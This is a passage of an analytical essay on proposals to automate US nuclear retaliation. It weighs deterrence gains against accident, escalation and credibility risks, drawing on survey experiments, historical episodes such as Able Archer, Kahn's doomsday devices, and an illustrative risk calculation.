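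Explicit threats also had drawbacks for Russia. They made the public see it as more dangerous, more willing to increase defence spending significantly, and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Automation did not significantly strengthen these effects, perhaps because people were already so alarmed that their answers could hardly change. It did make people more afraid of accidents. That fear might discourage a government from building such a system, but it might also help a government that wanted to frighten its opponent.

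### From Estonia to an attack on the United States

Putin's threat in the experiments was hard to believe because he would be starting a nuclear war over a conventional battle, against countries that could retaliate. The MPs put the chance that he would do it at under 40 percent, so automation could make the threat much more believable. Most people would more readily believe that the United States would answer a nuclear attack on its own territory.

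British voters and MPs were deciding whether to help an ally, whereas Lowther and McGiffin want to deter Russian or Chinese leaders who are considering a first strike. The participants knew that their answers would not launch a missile. The story told them that the automated system existed and was switched on, which a real adversary would have to find out.

The experiments are therefore weak evidence that an American dead hand would prevent a nuclear attack, and better evidence that an aggressor might gain something by automating a threat. In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest" and advise NATO governments to rehearse their response to such a threat but not to copy it.

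One part of the 2024 American proposal resembles Putin's threat, because the president's warning could also cover a conventional attack. Schwartz and Horowitz think automation might make the threat of a nuclear response to a conventional attack or a major cyberattack more believable. If so, the proposal might add most to deterrence when the president would have the least reason to want a nuclear launch.

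### Announcing the switch in a crisis

In War on the Rocks, Lowther and McGiffin say that a president would announce the switch to automatic mode to encourage restraint and "enable de-escalation". The announcement might work if the adversary was considering an attack on Washington in the hope that nobody would be left to respond. That hope is most dangerous in a crisis, so a crisis is a sensible time to try to remove it.

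The adversary could also take the announcement as a sign that the United States was about to attack. A president planning a first strike would want American forces to be able to respond even if the enemy hit back at Washington, and automatic mode would help ensure that they could.

The Soviet Union made a mistake of this kind in the early 1980s. It used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike, but the data officials chose to give it tended to confirm their existing fears. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, this bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in response to a NATO exercise called Able Archer. A president's announcement that American missiles would launch automatically might have alarmed Soviet leaders even more than the exercise did.

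The strategist Herman Kahn expected a similar reaction to a much more extreme device. In a 1960 book, excerpted by Air Force Magazine as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), he imagined a computer that would destroy all human life if, for example, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. He wrote that many people would consider building it the most provocative thing a country could do short of attacking, and he expected the Soviet Union to rush to build its own.

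Russia might respond to an American automatic system by turning on one of its own. A false alarm in either country could then start a war. If the two systems were equally prone to false alarms and their errors were independent, the risk would be roughly twice that of one system. If one side launched by mistake, the other side's system would retaliate before the first side's leaders could explain what had happened.

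The announcement would also make American sensors a more attractive target, since blinding or confusing a few of them might stop the automatic response. Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran war games in which military officers, officials and academics could exploit a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command network to disable it. Many chose to do so, though the games did not include an automatic retaliation system. Schwartz and Horowitz report that in one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups that could exploit the weakness went on to launch a nuclear attack.

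An attack on the sensors could start a nuclear war. James Johnson notes in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* that Russian strategists once proposed treating an attack on Russia's warning systems as a sign that a nuclear attack was coming. The Russian government left the proposal out of its final doctrine. But American officers might reach the same conclusion if their satellites failed during a crisis, even if the enemy had only wanted to disable automatic mode.

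Johnson also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signs that an enemy wants to calm a crisis. Governments often try to appear determined while they look for a way out. An American president could respond to a quiet Russian offer by switching back to manual mode, but might leave the system on longer for fear of looking weak. The risk of an accident would then grow each day.

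### Why a secret system would not deter, and a public one might not convince

In the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons, but does not tell the United States. Field recalls the film's joke that keeping the machine secret defeats its purpose. Secrecy also limited the deterrent value of Perimeter, the real Soviet system, though the system could still reassure Soviet leaders who knew about it.

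A president could avoid the mistake in the film by announcing the switch, but would then have to persuade the adversary that it was true, when only a software setting had changed. The United States could show an adversary the software, but Schwartz and Horowitz think a country would be very unlikely to share its source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it.

The adversary would also have good reason to suspect a bluff. If announcing automatic mode could restrain an enemy, a president could announce it and secretly leave the system in manual mode, gaining some of the benefit with no added risk of an automatic launch. Suppose that in the crisis example, Russian leaders think automatic mode would raise the chance of retaliation from 95 to 99 percent, but see only a 50 percent chance that the announcement is true. They would put the overall chance of retaliation at 97 percent. A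 first strike would then be worth −96.7 to them, still slightly better than waiting at −97.

The opposite failure, automating the forces without being able to prove it to the enemy, would be worse. Johnson borrows an image from Kahn and compares a country in this position to a driver in a game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel but cannot throw it out of the window, so the other driver does not know that the first can no longer swerve. The United States would take on all the risk of an accidental launch for little or no extra deterrence.

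Schwartz and Horowitz suggest several reasons why an adversary might believe the claim:

- A leader who announces the switch in public stakes a reputation on it.
- Spies or intercepted messages may support the claim.
- A country losing a war has more reason to take the risk.
- An autocrat known to distrust the military has more reason to prefer a machine.

A government could also test part of the system where its adversary can see it. None of these methods would provide certainty, but Schwartz and Horowitz argue that even a reasonable possibility might make an enemy more cautious. Their argument seems more plausible for threats like Putin's, which people would otherwise doubt, than for American retaliation, which people already expect.

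Official American policy has promised a human in the loop since 2022, so an adversary hearing that the system was now automatic would have to decide whether the president had abandoned the policy or was bluffing. The president could cancel the policy beforehand to make the threat more believable, but other countries would then know that the United States was preparing to use automatic launch.

Publishing the stored responses might also make the threat clearer. But a Russian planner who learned that an attack on two bases would bring a strike on two Russian bases might consider that loss acceptable, or could design an attack to match the mildest stored scenario. Keeping the responses secret would make such planning harder, but would also make it harder to show that the machine was ready to use them.

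### How safe would the system have to be?

According to the Hudson Institute, a research centre that Kahn helped to found, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. His imaginary Doomsday Machine was very frightening and almost impossible to stop. Kahn thought it would give deterrence the best chance of working, but called it "totally unsatisfactory" because a failure would kill too many people and nobody could intervene.

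Lowther and McGiffin's system would be far less destructive, since a president could preset limited responses aimed only at the attacker. It is closer to another of Kahn's inventions, the Homicide Pact Machine, which would automatically destroy an attacking country but not the whole world. He thought this machine had many of the same drawbacks in a less extreme form. By his test, any gain in deterrence from Lowther and McGiffin's system would still have to be worth the consequences if it fails.

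Let *r* be the yearly risk of a nuclear attack without automation, *c* the fraction by which automation reduces that risk, and *a* the extra yearly risk of an accidental launch with automation. If an attack and an accidental launch would be equally bad, automation makes the country safer only if *a* is less than *c* × *r*.

Suppose the yearly risk of attack is 0.1 percent and automation cuts it by a fifth. The extra risk of an accidental launch must then stay below 0.02 percent a year, or once in 5,000 years. All the figures in this table are invented:

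| Case | Yearly risk of attack | Cut from automation | Highest acceptable extra accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 0.1% | One fifth | 0.02% a year, or once in 5,000 years |
| Submarines already deter almost every attack | 0.1% | One fiftieth | 0.002% a year, or once in 50,000 years |
| Crisis | 10% | One fifth | 2% a year, or once in 50 years |
| Crisis in which the announcement frightens the enemy as much as it restrains it | 10% | None | None |

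If a convincing false alarm occurred once in 100 years and the system responded to it, the accident risk would be 1 percent a year. That is fifty times the limit for ordinary times, so leaving the system on automatic permanently would be a mistake under these assumptions. The risk would be low enough in the crisis with a 2 percent limit, which supports Lowther and McGiffin's idea of switching to automatic only when an attack seems much more likely. But if the crisis made false alarms ten times as common, the risk would be 10 percent a year, which is above that limit too.

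Cutting the risk of attack by a fifth may also be harder than it sounds, because a threat can deter only deliberate attacks. If half of the risk came from accidental or unauthorized enemy launches, automation would have to prevent 40 percent of deliberate attacks to reduce the total risk by a fifth.

An accidental launch might do half as much harm as a deliberate enemy attack if the system had ordered only a limited strike and the other country responded with restraint. The acceptable accident rate would then double to once in 2,500 years. But a mistaken American strike could instead bring full Russian retaliation, and many people would consider it worse for the United States to have started the war.

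Engineers would struggle to prove that the system met even the basic limit. A machine that caused an accident on average once in 5,000 years would probably run for decades without one, so decades without an accident would be weak evidence that the system was safe enough. Engineers would need about 15,000 years of accident-free operation to rule out a higher accident rate with 95 percent confidence from experience alone. They could simulate thousands of years on many computers at once, but the simulations would include only the kinds of false alarm they had thought of.
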